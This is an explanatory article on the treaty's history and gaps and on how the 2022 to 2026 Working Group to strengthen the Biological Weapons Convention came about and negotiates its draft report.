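# The Working Group on Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, 2022 to 2026

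## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require, and what does it lack?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological weapons and weapons that use toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war, so governments could still build and keep them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists 189 states parties, or countries bound by the treaty, on its web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

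The treaty has no inspectors and no organisation of its own. In 2022 its states parties set up a Working Group to propose remedies. The group's last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026, and a conference in 2027 could adopt the results. Most of the delegates' disagreements stem from the wording of the 1972 text, which has only fifteen articles.

### The ban in Article I

Under Article I, each state party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). The ban also extends to weapons, equipment and delivery systems that someone has designed for spreading these substances in war or for another hostile purpose.

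Under Article I, a state may hold a germ only if the type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose, a test specialists call the general purpose criterion. There is no list of forbidden germs. Article I permits a vaccine maker, for example, to keep a few frozen vials of anthrax bacteria to find out whether a new vaccine works. If the same firm grew hundreds of litres of the bacteria and dried them into a breathable powder, with no peaceful project that needed that amount or form, Article I would prohibit the holding. It would also prohibit a sprayer designed to release the powder over a town, even if the sprayer were empty.

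This wording has the advantage of not going out of date. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion covers pathogens and toxins nobody has yet discovered. States parties have repeatedly confirmed the broad reading. In 1986 they agreed that Article I applies to all agents, natural or artificially created, and in 1991 that it covers agents that attack animals and plants as well as people. In 1996 they reaffirmed that the Convention effectively bans use too, although Article I does not list use among the acts it prohibits.

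The drawback of a definition based on purpose is that purpose is hard to prove. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspecting it does not reveal what its owner intends. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, attributes the treaty's main weakness to this problem: states parties have no mechanism for verifying compliance. The paper nonetheless supports keeping the definition and proposes judging intent from outward signs, namely unjustified possession of dangerous agents, the quality of oversight, negligence and openness.

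In an essay for UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore, argues that the present provisions do not fully address synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new traits. She warns that the treaty risks becoming ineffective without specific guidelines. This seems too strong as a criticism of the treaty's scope, since Article I already covers an engineered virus with no peaceful justification. Her argument is stronger when it concerns how the treaty is applied, because states parties have no agreed way to decide whether a particular laboratory's work on an engineered virus is justified.

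### Duties to refrain and duties to act

Diplomats call a requirement not to do something a negative obligation. Article I is the main one, and Article III adds another: a state party may not transfer biological weapons to anyone, or help or encourage anyone to make or acquire them. Positive obligations require a state to act. Article II, for instance, obliges states to destroy any biological weapons they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes. The other articles that matter for the Working Group are these:

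- **Article IV** obliges each state party to take whatever national measures it needs to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In practice this means laws and regulations, from export controls to criminal penalties.
- **Article V** obliges states parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty.
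- **Article VI** gives a state party that suspects a breach the right to complain to the UN Security Council, with evidence. All states parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
- **Article VII** obliges states parties to assist a state party that asks for help, if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed it to danger.
- **Article X** obliges states parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and gives them the right to take part in it. They must also apply the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.
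- **Article XII** provides for a conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty is working and to take account of new science.

Article X contains obligations of both kinds, and states parties have quarrelled over it for decades. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute in which some states parties feel that richer members have done too little to share technology. Some also regard a refusal to license a biotechnology export as a breach of the article, while the states that refuse such licences regard the refusal as a precaution against weapons. This dispute is one reason the distinction between obligations matters in the negotiations. Checking whether a government has hidden a weapon requires quite different evidence from checking whether it has shared enough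 technology, and states parties disagree on whether a verification system should do both.

The most prominent use of Articles V and VI came in 2022, when Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violations. Russia first convened a consultative meeting under Article V. According to *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, published on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, a large majority of the participating states rejected the accusations in their national statements, but the meeting reached no consensus on their merit. Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission of investigation, which needed nine votes. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while Britain, France and the United States voted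 against it and the other ten members abstained. A better-supported complaint could still fail, since any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

### What the chemical weapons treaty has

The Biological Weapons Convention is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments concluded in 1993 and brought into force in 1997. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 193 parties to the chemical treaty. It has a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own inspectors. Parties must declare their weapons and relevant facilities, and inspectors visit some declared sites each year. The treaty's annex also has rules for investigating alleged use and for challenge inspections, which one party can request at a site in another. By 2023 the OPCW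 had overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles.

Syria shows how the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system works in a hard case. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 27 production facilities and 1,300 metric tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. OPCW inspectors checked everything Syria declared, and other countries helped to destroy it. The inspectors soon realised that the declaration was inaccurate. Although Syria was not honest, the system gave an independent body a declaration to check and the access to check it.

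No comparable body exists for biology. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2021), observes that the whole treaty is barely half as long as one article of the chemical convention, and that it relies on consultation and complaint instead of verification. Since 1986 states parties have also agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as laboratories and unusual outbreaks. These confidence-building measures are politically but not legally binding, and no inspector checks them. Outside the treaty, the UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but it does not cover unused stockpiles.

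The absence of inspectors had consequences early on. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 65 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. After the Cold War, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work was the cause. At the first conference to review the treaty, in March 1980, states parties could do little about their suspicions. As Revill and colleagues recount, they set the outbreak aside until they had agreed their final declaration.

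Verification is the largest gap. UNODA's anniversary volume also names uneven national implementation and difficulty keeping pace with science. States parties have no standing body to advise them on new research. In SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a review of events in 2025, Filippa Lentzos writes that the norm against biological weapons is strong, but states have found it difficult to turn it into effective institutions.

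### The attempt to add verification, 1991 to 2001

States parties have tried once before to close the gap. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX reported in September 1993 that such measures could, to varying degrees, raise confidence that states were keeping their obligations. A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to draft a legally binding instrument that would also cover cooperation under Article X. The group began work in January 1995 and moved to negotiating a draft protocol in 1997, and its chair presented a compromise text in April 2001. On 25 July 2001 the United States announced that the approach could not achieve the group's mandate. Its reasons, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), were that the protocol would not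 improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that sought biological weapons, and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The American decision ended the negotiation, and the group could not agree on a report of its work. The talks had faced other obstacles. Revill and colleagues note that progress had slowed by 1999, as positions hardened on investigations, declarations and export controls, and that industry bodies had reservations about inspections.

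### How states parties take decisions

The failure of 2001 shaped the treaty's current system of meetings. The most important is the Review Conference, which brings all states parties together in Geneva about every five years, usually for three weeks. Article XII provided for only one such conference, so states had to agree at the first, in 1980, to hold another. Nine have been held so far, and the tenth is due in 2027. Each conference reviews the treaty article by article and can record "additional understandings" of what an article means or how states should carry it out. It also decides on work for the years ahead. Some of these decisions renew existing arrangements, which can lapse if the conference deadlocks.

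The Fifth Review Conference opened four months after the protocol talks broke down, and its delegates could not agree on a final report. They adjourned for almost a year, and in November 2002 they agreed only to a programme of annual meetings to discuss set topics and promote "common understanding and effective action". The annual Meeting of States Parties dates from that decision. CBW Events reported in February 2026 that some delegations wanted this meeting to take administrative and substantive decisions between Review Conferences, while others wanted to reserve such powers for the Review Conference itself. The 2017 annual meeting set a precedent for the wider role when it adopted a work programme, a task the 2016 Review Conference had passed to it after failing to agree on one.

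The convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a small office in UNODA's Geneva branch. The 2006 Review Conference created the unit with three full-time posts, according to a history of the treaty's institutions, *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018). The unit services meetings, handles the annual reports and encourages more countries to join. It has no power to inspect, and it would close if a Review Conference failed to renew its mandate.

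All these meetings work by consensus, so they adopt a decision only if no state party objects. Review Conferences do this more by custom than by strict rule, since Rule 28 of their rules of procedure allows a vote once the president has exhausted all efforts at consensus and waited a further 48 hours. Revill and colleagues found that states parties had never held such a vote up to 2021. Most of the experts they interviewed advised against voting because it could divide the membership, though some specialists would accept a vote if nothing else would bring progress. The waiting period also makes a vote less practical, because a president can seldom claim to have exhausted every effort before the final day. Defenders of consensus regard it as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while critics say it gives each government a veto.

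For preparation and bargaining, states parties sort themselves into regional groups, each with a coordinator who speaks for it, and the main conference offices traditionally rotate among three of them. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* sets out their membership:

- The **Western Group** has 33 members, among them the United States and most of western Europe, but also Japan, South Korea and Argentina.
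- The **Eastern European Group** has 26 members and extends into Central Asia.
- The **Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States** is by far the largest, with well over a hundred members. China sits with it, although China does not belong to the Non-Aligned Movement itself.

Disagreements over Article X tend to divide many Western governments from many non-aligned governments. At the Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, Russia withdrew from the Eastern European Group and announced a new "Group of One", of which it is the only member. Every state party could already block a decision under consensus, so the move gave Russia no new power to do so.

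## How did the 2022 Review Conference come to create the Working Group?

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, a year late because of the pandemic and nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Delegates negotiated a large package of new bodies, staff and funds. In the last two days they cut most of it, and the Working Group was the main part they kept.

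The president had little time to prepare. The post belonged by rotation to the non-aligned group, which gave it up in January 2022 but kept its claim to the tenth conference. Lentzos recounts in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the Western Group then nominated Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, on condition that the conference move from August to the end of the year. Bencini told UN News that the meeting had to "break the deadlock" over verification (Johnson 2022, *Key biological weapons treaty talks must break deadlock, urges President*). Prospects looked poor because the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended that August without an agreed document.

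### The quarrel over Ukraine

In Geneva, Russia repeated its accusations against Ukraine and the United States over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Guthrie's daily reports, collected in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), show how much of the first week the dispute took up. Russia interrupted Ukraine's statement four times, arguing that the war was outside the treaty's scope, and each time Bencini let Ukraine continue. When NATO's speaker turned to Russian disinformation, Russia objected that observer organisations had no right to speak, and the conference never settled the point. Russia left the Eastern European Group on the opening day after, by its account, a member of the group had blocked Russia's nominees for conference posts.

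The dispute also affected the text of the final document. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, report that Russia wanted the document to stress the need for further investigation of its allegations and to say that the American and Ukrainian answers had been insufficient. Russia also proposed a group of government experts to write guidelines for investigations under Article VI.

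### What the delegations wanted

Delegations were closer on other subjects than they had been for years, largely because the United States had changed its position. In late 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, had proposed a process to examine compliance, the subject of the negotiations that the United States had ended in 2001. At the Review Conference the American delegation spoke favourably of "verification measures", which according to Guthrie it had not done for many such conferences. It also accepted the idea of a body on peaceful cooperation, which the United States had previously opposed because it feared that some members would use it to attack export controls.

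Canada and the Netherlands proposed draft text for a temporary group of experts on compliance, which had more than twenty co-sponsors, most of them European. Several Western governments now openly asked for compliance measures, after staying fairly quiet about the issue while the United States opposed such measures.

Many non-aligned states came to the conference with two long-standing demands. One was a legally binding protocol with verification, and Cuba proposed a new ad hoc group to strengthen the treaty in this way. The other was a committee on cooperation under Article X. Western countries had strongly resisted letting such a committee scrutinise refused exports, and the version Azerbaijan presented for the non-aligned group dropped that task. No Western delegation commented on this version when the conference's main committee considered it.

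Regular advice on science had the broadest support. Almost every delegation that mentioned the subject in the opening debate favoured some kind of standing review. Iran was less enthusiastic, and said that any review should have "tangible results for developing states". Iran and Cuba also complained that unilateral coercive measures, the diplomatic term for sanctions imposed without UN authority, denied them vaccines and equipment in breach of Article X.

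### How the package shrank

A Review Conference normally adopts one document in three parts: a factual account of the meeting, a declaration with an article-by-article review of the treaty, and a set of decisions about future work. Delegates negotiate the last two parts together, so a dispute about one can hold up the other. The table tracks the main decisions through the final week, from the drafts that CBW Events described to the text the conference adopted.

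| | Draft of 11 December | Draft of 14 December | Draft of 15 December | Adopted 16 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow-on group** | Group of Experts, 15 days a year | Group of Experts, two ten-day meetings a year | Working Group, 15 days a year | Working Group, 15 days a year |
| **Science review** | Scientific Advisory Process | Scientific Advisory Board, with many details gone | Scientific Advisory Group and a smaller Scientific Reporting Committee | Decision to develop a mechanism |
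| **Cooperation** | Steering group, trust fund and action plan | Steering group, trust fund and action plan | Advisory group, trust fund and action plan | Decision to develop a mechanism |
| **New posts in the Implementation Support Unit** | Four | Two | Two | One, until 2027 |

The science proposal was the most developed of these. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the diplomat in charge of it, had worked with delegates for months on its terms of reference and rules of procedure. He settled on a hybrid, with one body open to all states parties and another of limited size. On 6 December, at least one delegation strongly criticised the idea in a closed session. The draft that delegates received on the morning of 14 December kept the hybrid but left out so much detail that many asked how its parts would work together. Others complained that the science and cooperation proposals were out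 of balance.

Late that day Iran rejected most of the decisions in the draft. When Guthrie asked why, its delegation cited sanctions. Iran had also struck out the substantive decisions at the 2016 Review Conference, but it gave a different reason then, arguing that a busy programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable to negotiate a binding agreement. That argument would have been harder to make in 2022, when verification was under discussion again.

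On the evening of 15 December, delegates discussed the science and cooperation sections together in informal talks. They shortened the science section and left the cooperation section mostly intact. Shortly after 11 p.m., a much smaller group moved to a room upstairs. By the next afternoon, each section was down to two sentences, and the wording of the two was nearly identical. The matching text suggests that some delegations would not accept a detailed description of one body without a detailed description of the other, although no public record of the night's bargaining confirms this.

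Iran's objection seems to have made the detailed versions of these proposals impossible to adopt, though other countries may have been content to see them go. Mackby and Katakam write that Iran had long opposed a science body, which had supporters in every regional group, and its statement on 14 December covered nearly everything that was later dropped. But some of the detail on science had been removed before Iran spoke. Bencini, interviewed days after the conference by Giacomo (2023) in *Assessing the Ninth BWC Review Conference*, said only that "countries" could not join the consensus on the two bodies, and declined to name them. Iran's fellow members of the non-aligned group lost a good deal, including the cooperation body and trust fund that would have served many of them.

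The conference also dropped a database for matching offers and requests for emergency help under Article VII and an endorsement of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China had initiated with American support. Some states parties insisted on removing references to COVID-19, and the adopted document mentions the pandemic only to explain delays to meetings. The only language on gender that remained was a phrase about balanced recruitment to the Implementation Support Unit.

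The conference adopted no declaration because Russia and the United States could not agree on its wording. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that Bencini asked delegations on the last morning whether they could accept the declaration. After many minutes of silence, Russia said it could not. Bencini told Giacomo that Russia had proposed wording the United States would not accept. Bencini removed the whole declaration, and at 6.14 p.m. the conference adopted the rest of the text. Guthrie called the method "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", since delegates had either cut the contested items or passed them to the new group.

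### The mandate

With the declaration gone, the decisions became Part II of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), numbered BWC/CONF.IX/9. In paragraph 8 the conference set up a Working Group open to all states parties. Its task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to make recommendations that would strengthen the treaty and give it firmer institutions. The group must address measures on seven topics:

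- (a) cooperation between countries, and help for those that need it, under Article X;
- (b) advances in science and technology that bear on the treaty;
- (c) confidence-building and transparency;
- (d) compliance and verification;
- (e) national implementation;
- (f) assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
- (g) organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

Governments that wanted a protocol could point out that the phrase about legally binding measures left the group free to recommend one, while governments that did not want one could rely on the word "possible". The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate was firmer, since it instructed that group to draft a binding instrument. In paragraph 9 the conference added that the new group does not replace or change the 1994 mandate, so states that still regard that mandate as valid gave up nothing by agreeing.

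The conference gave the group fifteen days a year for substantive meetings from 2023 to 2026, or sixty days in all, plus two days in March 2023 to organise itself. It urged the group to finish "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025", but set no penalty for finishing later. The group missed that date. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), it had used fifty of its sixty days when it met in August 2026 and still had no agreed report. The expected increase in states' contributions was modest. The Implementation Support Unit estimated that a state paying $7,000 a year towards the treaty's costs would pay about $8,000 under the new programme.

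The group works by consensus and, under paragraph 16, adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work". States parties then consider the report at the Tenth Review Conference, or earlier at a Special Conference if enough of them ask for one, and decide on any further action.

Several governments could claim some credit for the Working Group. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) later described it as established "along the lines of Russia's proposal". Canada and the Netherlands had also proposed a group together, and Cuba and Pakistan had each submitted their own plan for one.

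### Two readings of paragraphs 18 and 19

The two bodies that delegates could not agree on still appear in paragraphs 18 and 19. In paragraph 18, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X. Paragraph 19 uses the same wording for a mechanism to review science and technology and advise states parties. Under both paragraphs, the Working Group "will make appropriate recommendations" so that the mechanism can be established.

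A supporter of the mechanisms can read this to mean that the conference agreed in 2022 that both would exist, and asked the Working Group only to design them. The layout of the document helps this argument. Cooperation and science were already on the group's list of topics, so separate decisions about them, in separate sections, would have been pointless unless they went further than the list.

The conference does not seem to have committed governments to establishing a mechanism. It decided only "to develop" one "with a view to establishing" it, and a government can work towards an aim without promising to reach it. The last sentence of each paragraph of the decision also makes the mechanism depend on recommendations that the group can adopt only if nobody objects. No mechanism existed when the conference closed, and any state party could still prevent one.

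The wording also leaves unclear when the group can submit recommendations on the mechanisms. They must wait until the group has finished all seven topics if they belong in the report described in paragraph 16, but they could go to a Special Conference earlier if they are separate from that report. Neither paragraph 18 nor paragraph 19 refers to paragraph 16, so the text does not settle the question. According to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), Russia relied on the first reading in December 2024 to stop an attempt at early adoption, although Bencini, who had presided when states agreed the wording, rejected that reading.

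Negotiators often leave such gaps on purpose, because governments that would reject either clear version of a sentence may accept an ambiguous one. Here the ambiguity postponed the argument to the Working Group, which had to design the same two bodies under the same consensus rule. Guthrie, in reflections he marked as personal in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), asked whether the difficulties the conference had failed to resolve would reappear there.

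### Did the conference break a 21-year deadlock?

Bencini told Giacomo that the treaty had been stuck since the verification talks collapsed in 2001, and that "we've succeeded in breaking the deadlock". His case rests mainly on topic (d), compliance and verification. For two decades states parties had held annual meetings on other subjects, while no official body had a mandate to work on verification. The most recent programme of meetings, from 2017 to 2020, had ended with no agreed conclusions. In December 2022 every state party, including the United States, Russia and Iran, accepted that a standing group would work on compliance and verification and could recommend binding measures.

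The text commits states parties to little more than holding the meetings, paying for them and considering the resulting report. They did not agree to negotiate a protocol, accept any form of inspection or create either mechanism. In the same interview, Bencini described the substance of the agreement as "what we're going to discuss for the next five years". He also said that the approach of twenty years earlier would not work now, so resuming the old protocol talks, as some non-aligned states wanted, was not a solution. The conference did not resolve the disagreement over resuming those talks.

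His claim holds for the deadlock over whether to discuss verification officially, which had begun to loosen a year earlier with the change in American policy, but not for the deadlock over what verification should consist of. In *What's Next?*, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called the outcome a modest success but judged that the two mechanisms had survived "only in a far weaker form". There was also little goodwill. In the closing statements, Russia blamed an unnamed country, presumably the United States, for the loss of the declaration. The American representative replied with an attack on President Putin's government, and the US delegation walked out.

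Bencini repeated his verdict when he said farewell to the Working Group on 21 August 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. But he warned that if the group failed in December, the treaty would fall back to where it had stood in 2021, before the conference, because nobody was going to repeat the exercise.

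## How does the Working Group negotiate?

The Working Group meets in Geneva two or three times a year. Until August 2025 its delegates mostly discussed one topic at a time. Since December 2025 they have negotiated the wording of a single draft report.

| Session | Dates | Main task | Formal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15–16 March 2023 | Organisation | Officers and schedule |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | Cooperation, science, national implementation | No recommendations |
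| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | Confidence-building, verification | No recommendations |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | Emergency assistance, science, cooperation | No recommendations |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Assistance, confidence-building, verification, the two mechanisms | No report of any kind |
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | Five topics and the rolling text | Procedural report |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | First reading of the draft report | Procedural report |
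| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Draft report | Procedural report |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Draft report | Procedural report |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Adoption of the final report | Not yet held |

A procedural report records who attended and which documents delegations submitted. It contains no recommendations, so the group had formally made none after nine sessions.

The timetable also depended on consensus. The BWC Working Group attached a schedule to the report of its first session, under which delegates would write the final report before the end of 2025 if they all agreed to, and in 2026 otherwise. When the Seventh Session ran out of time, the Chair announced an extra session for February, and states parties took its five days from the two weeks they had planned for August.

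The group uses the rules of procedure of the 2022 Review Conference, as CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) notes. Those rules allow a vote as a last resort, but the group's own consensus requirement seems to rule out even that.

### The chairs and their Friends

Both of the group's chairs have been Brazilian ambassadors. The first was Flávio Damico. A UN official confirmed his nomination on the opening morning, according to BWPP's *The first day of the BWC Working Group organizational meeting* (2023). BWPP, the BioWeapons Prevention Project, is a network of non-governmental organisations for which Guthrie writes daily reports. In 2024 Brazil made Damico its ambassador to Ecuador, and his successor in Geneva, Frederico Meyer, took over as chair that August. Meyer had served in Brazil's disarmament delegation during the last stage of the protocol talks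 that collapsed in 2001. The two vice-chairs are now Anne Lazar-Sury of France and Irakli Jgenti of Georgia.

Meyer starts meetings on time, which some delegates were not used to, and he shows when he is annoyed. Guthrie, in reflections he marked as personal, described Meyer as firm but hard to predict, and thought this had probably increased Meyer's influence over the discussions.

Before 2025 the Friends of the Chair, diplomats whom the Chair asks to lead work on a particular topic, did much of the drafting. Each topic has had between two and four Friends, usually from different regions. In 2025 the Friends for verification came from the Netherlands and Mexico, and those for confidence-building from Switzerland and Peru. Most diplomats change posts every three or four years, so the group keeps losing people who know its history. Meyer announced three replacements among the Friends at the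 opening of the December 2024 session. Guthrie estimated that perhaps only a handful of the delegates present in February 2026 had taken part in the briefings on science advice that preceded the 2022 conference.

### From working paper to draft report

A proposal usually begins as a working paper, which one or more states submit under their own names. The Friends then try to combine the ideas on their topic in a "non-paper", a text without official status that commits nobody.

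The plan for a database of emergency help shows how a proposal moves through the Working Group. France and India proposed the database in 2015, and delegates received an updated working paper at the Fourth Session in August 2024. By December 2024, the Friends for emergency assistance had concluded that no single overarching measure would win consensus. In their non-paper, they instead proposed three separate measures, including the database.

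In May 2025 Meyer wrote an "elements paper" based on the first five sessions and asked delegations to comment. He used their comments in the rolling text, which he sent out on 28 July, two weeks before the Sixth Session. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), he described the rolling text as a tool rather than an outcome in itself. It left out the cooperation and science mechanisms, which he was handling separately after Russia stopped his December 2024 plan for adopting them early.

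Delegates at the Sixth Session suggested rewriting the rolling text as if it were a conference decision. In October, delegations received Meyer's next full version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), as a document for the group to adopt. On 1 December he issued a shorter, 29-page draft with three annexes. Annex I contains recommendations on the seven topics, Annex II would set up the cooperation mechanism, and Annex III the science mechanism.

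Since then delegates have worked on numbered revisions, sometimes a new one every day. The Ninth Session alone produced Rev.2 to Rev.7, and the Implementation Support Unit circulated Rev.7 on 27 August 2026.

The emergency database reached the draft as part of four linked paragraphs in Annex I. On Monday 9 February 2026, Meyer asked Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, to work out their wording with a small group. By that afternoon, the group had proposed merging the database and two related online tools into one portal. The full meeting discussed the text on Tuesday and sent it back to Ahmed's group. On Wednesday, the French delegation said it was still waiting for instructions from its government. On Thursday, delegates provisionally accepted the four paragraphs as a package, more than ten years after the database was first proposed.

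### Green, yellow and uncoloured text

Since the Seventh Session, the drafts have used colours to mark this kind of provisional agreement. Green marks text that delegates have accepted in plenary, the formal meeting of all delegations. Yellow marks text accepted in informal consultations, which Meyer has held roughly once a month between sessions in 2026. Yellow text needs a further decision in plenary to become green. Text without colour is still open, and square brackets enclose wording that some delegations have proposed and others have not accepted.

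Green text is agreed *ad referendum*, meaning that delegations accept each passage on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If the document fails, no state is bound by anything it accepted. A government can therefore concede a point on verification in the hope of a gain on cooperation, and withdraw the concession if the gain never comes.

In practice, green text is harder to change than this suggests, because Meyer refuses to reopen it. On 9 December 2025, Kazakhstan added a reference to an international agency for biological security to a paragraph on verification. Germany proposed different wording but found no support, and the paragraph became green. The next day, Meyer suggested copying the wording into another section. Germany again proposed a change, this time with several supporters, including Kazakhstan. Meyer refused because a change would have set a precedent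 for reopening agreed paragraphs. Guthrie thought such a precedent would have reduced the chances of finishing that week. That seems right, though the refusal left the draft with wording that even Kazakhstan was willing to change.

### How the Chair saves time

Germany's first attempt failed because of a rule that Canada had suggested that day, under which an amendment falls if only one delegation supports it. Meyer had told delegates the day before that "consensus here is not a veto". However, the rule doesn't stop a single state from refusing to adopt the report.

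Meyer allowed no general statements at the Seventh Session, so that delegates would discuss only the text, but they still moved slowly. After two days and an evening meeting they had reached page 8 of 29, and the first three pages were almost entirely factual. On the Wednesday they spent six hours on about a page and a half. When the session closed on Friday, they were at the top of page 21 and had "parked" many paragraphs for later.

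When delegates disagreed about a paragraph, Meyer would ask them to meet and write a joint version. If they failed, he sometimes cut the passage. Guthrie had called this method "consensus by deletion" when he described the 2022 Review Conference. Deletion is quick, but it can remove what a delegation came to negotiate.

In February 2026 Meyer began limiting each delegation to three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph, and two more if someone proposed new wording. He also used small groups more, each with named coordinators and a short list of paragraphs or issues. He held informal consultations from 8 p.m., but told the plenary that Wednesday evening's had been "not very useful".

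### The clusters of August 2026

The small groups became the main method of negotiation at the Ninth Session. On 18 August, according to a United Nations transcript, France proposed grouping the open paragraphs by subject, because the same few disputes ran through the whole document. Meyer took up the idea the next morning. In the United Nations transcript *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, he calls the two percentage points gained in two days "unacceptable" and complains that the hall is so large he cannot see the people at the back.

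He announced seven clusters. Five went to meeting rooms on the floor below, with these facilitators:

- India and Norway on unilateral coercive measures;
- Peru on confidence-building measures;
- the Netherlands on compliance and verification;
- Canada and South Africa on the trust fund for cooperation;
- Pakistan on science and technology.

Meyer held back the other two, on the role of consensus in the future bodies and on the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, because delegations disagreed most on these issues.

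The facilitators returned to plenary at least once a day. If a cluster had new wording, the secretariat put it on the screen and Meyer asked whether he could turn it green. By Friday evening, the cluster on confidence-building had completed its section, and the clusters on verification and science had settled several paragraphs. The trust fund cluster had not agreed on any text.

Delegations can trade concessions more easily in a small group. India reported that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had sat on one side of its cluster and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other, and that both sides had made concessions. But delegations reopened parts of the bargain in plenary. According to the United Nations transcript of the last meeting, Cuba asked to replace "challenges" with "obstacles". The United States wanted the text to say that a new body "may" write a report,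 rather than that it "should". France pointed out that the small group had already tried and failed to choose between "may", "should" and "will". Meyer complained that delegations were making suggestions in plenary that they should have made in the small group downstairs.

### How much of the text is agreed?

About half of the draft was green when the Seventh Session closed in December 2025. Green and yellow text together rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the draft during the February session. On 18 August 2026 Meyer put the green share alone at 90.6 per cent, and when he closed the Ninth Session three days later, 93.5 per cent was green or yellow. He also gave a figure of 98.2 per cent, but this included bracketed text, which is by definition not agreed.

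These figures overstate how close the group is to a deal. They measure the amount of text, and the easiest text went green first, including the pages that repeat the mandate and list the officers. The hardest disputes can be over a few words. On 21 August delegates turned two paragraphs on the science mechanism green except for the words "by consensus", which stayed in brackets. Those two words hardly affect the percentage, but the dispute is over whether one state will be able to block the work of the new bodies. Meyer acknowledged in February that the remaining quarter might be the most difficult, and in August he compared the last few per cent to the final steps of a Himalayan climb.

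Yellow text has also proved less secure than its inclusion in the total suggests. On 17 August Meyer planned to begin the Ninth Session by turning yellow paragraphs green, a step that had gone fairly smoothly at earlier sessions. A delegation objected to the first one and objections to others followed, although most of the yellow paragraphs became green on the first reading. Some objections concerned wording next to the yellow text rather than the yellow text itself.

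Meyer asked several delegations why they now refused wording they had accepted in the informal consultations. He then invited everyone with a problem to a small group downstairs. One delegate told Guthrie it was the most crowded small-group meeting they had known. The meeting achieved little. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer told delegates not to blame their instructions, since every country had a capital. He adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they were serious.

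The public record does not fully explain the reversals on 17 August. Diplomats at an informal meeting may not yet have approval from their ministry, and a delegation that missed the meeting may see the wording for the first time in plenary. In February, delegates had blocked some yellow paragraphs because they wanted to settle related ones first. Yellow is best read as a sign that nobody at a particular informal meeting objected.

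### Who can follow the talks?

Plenary meetings are public, and the UN broadcasts them. As Meyer moved more work into informal settings, outsiders and some delegations found it harder to follow. In December 2025, after the annual Meeting of States Parties closed on its first day, he used the remaining days for consultations on the draft. Belgium objected that its experts had already gone home. Meyer suggested that they watch online, but Russia blocked a broadcast, arguing that the talks were informal.

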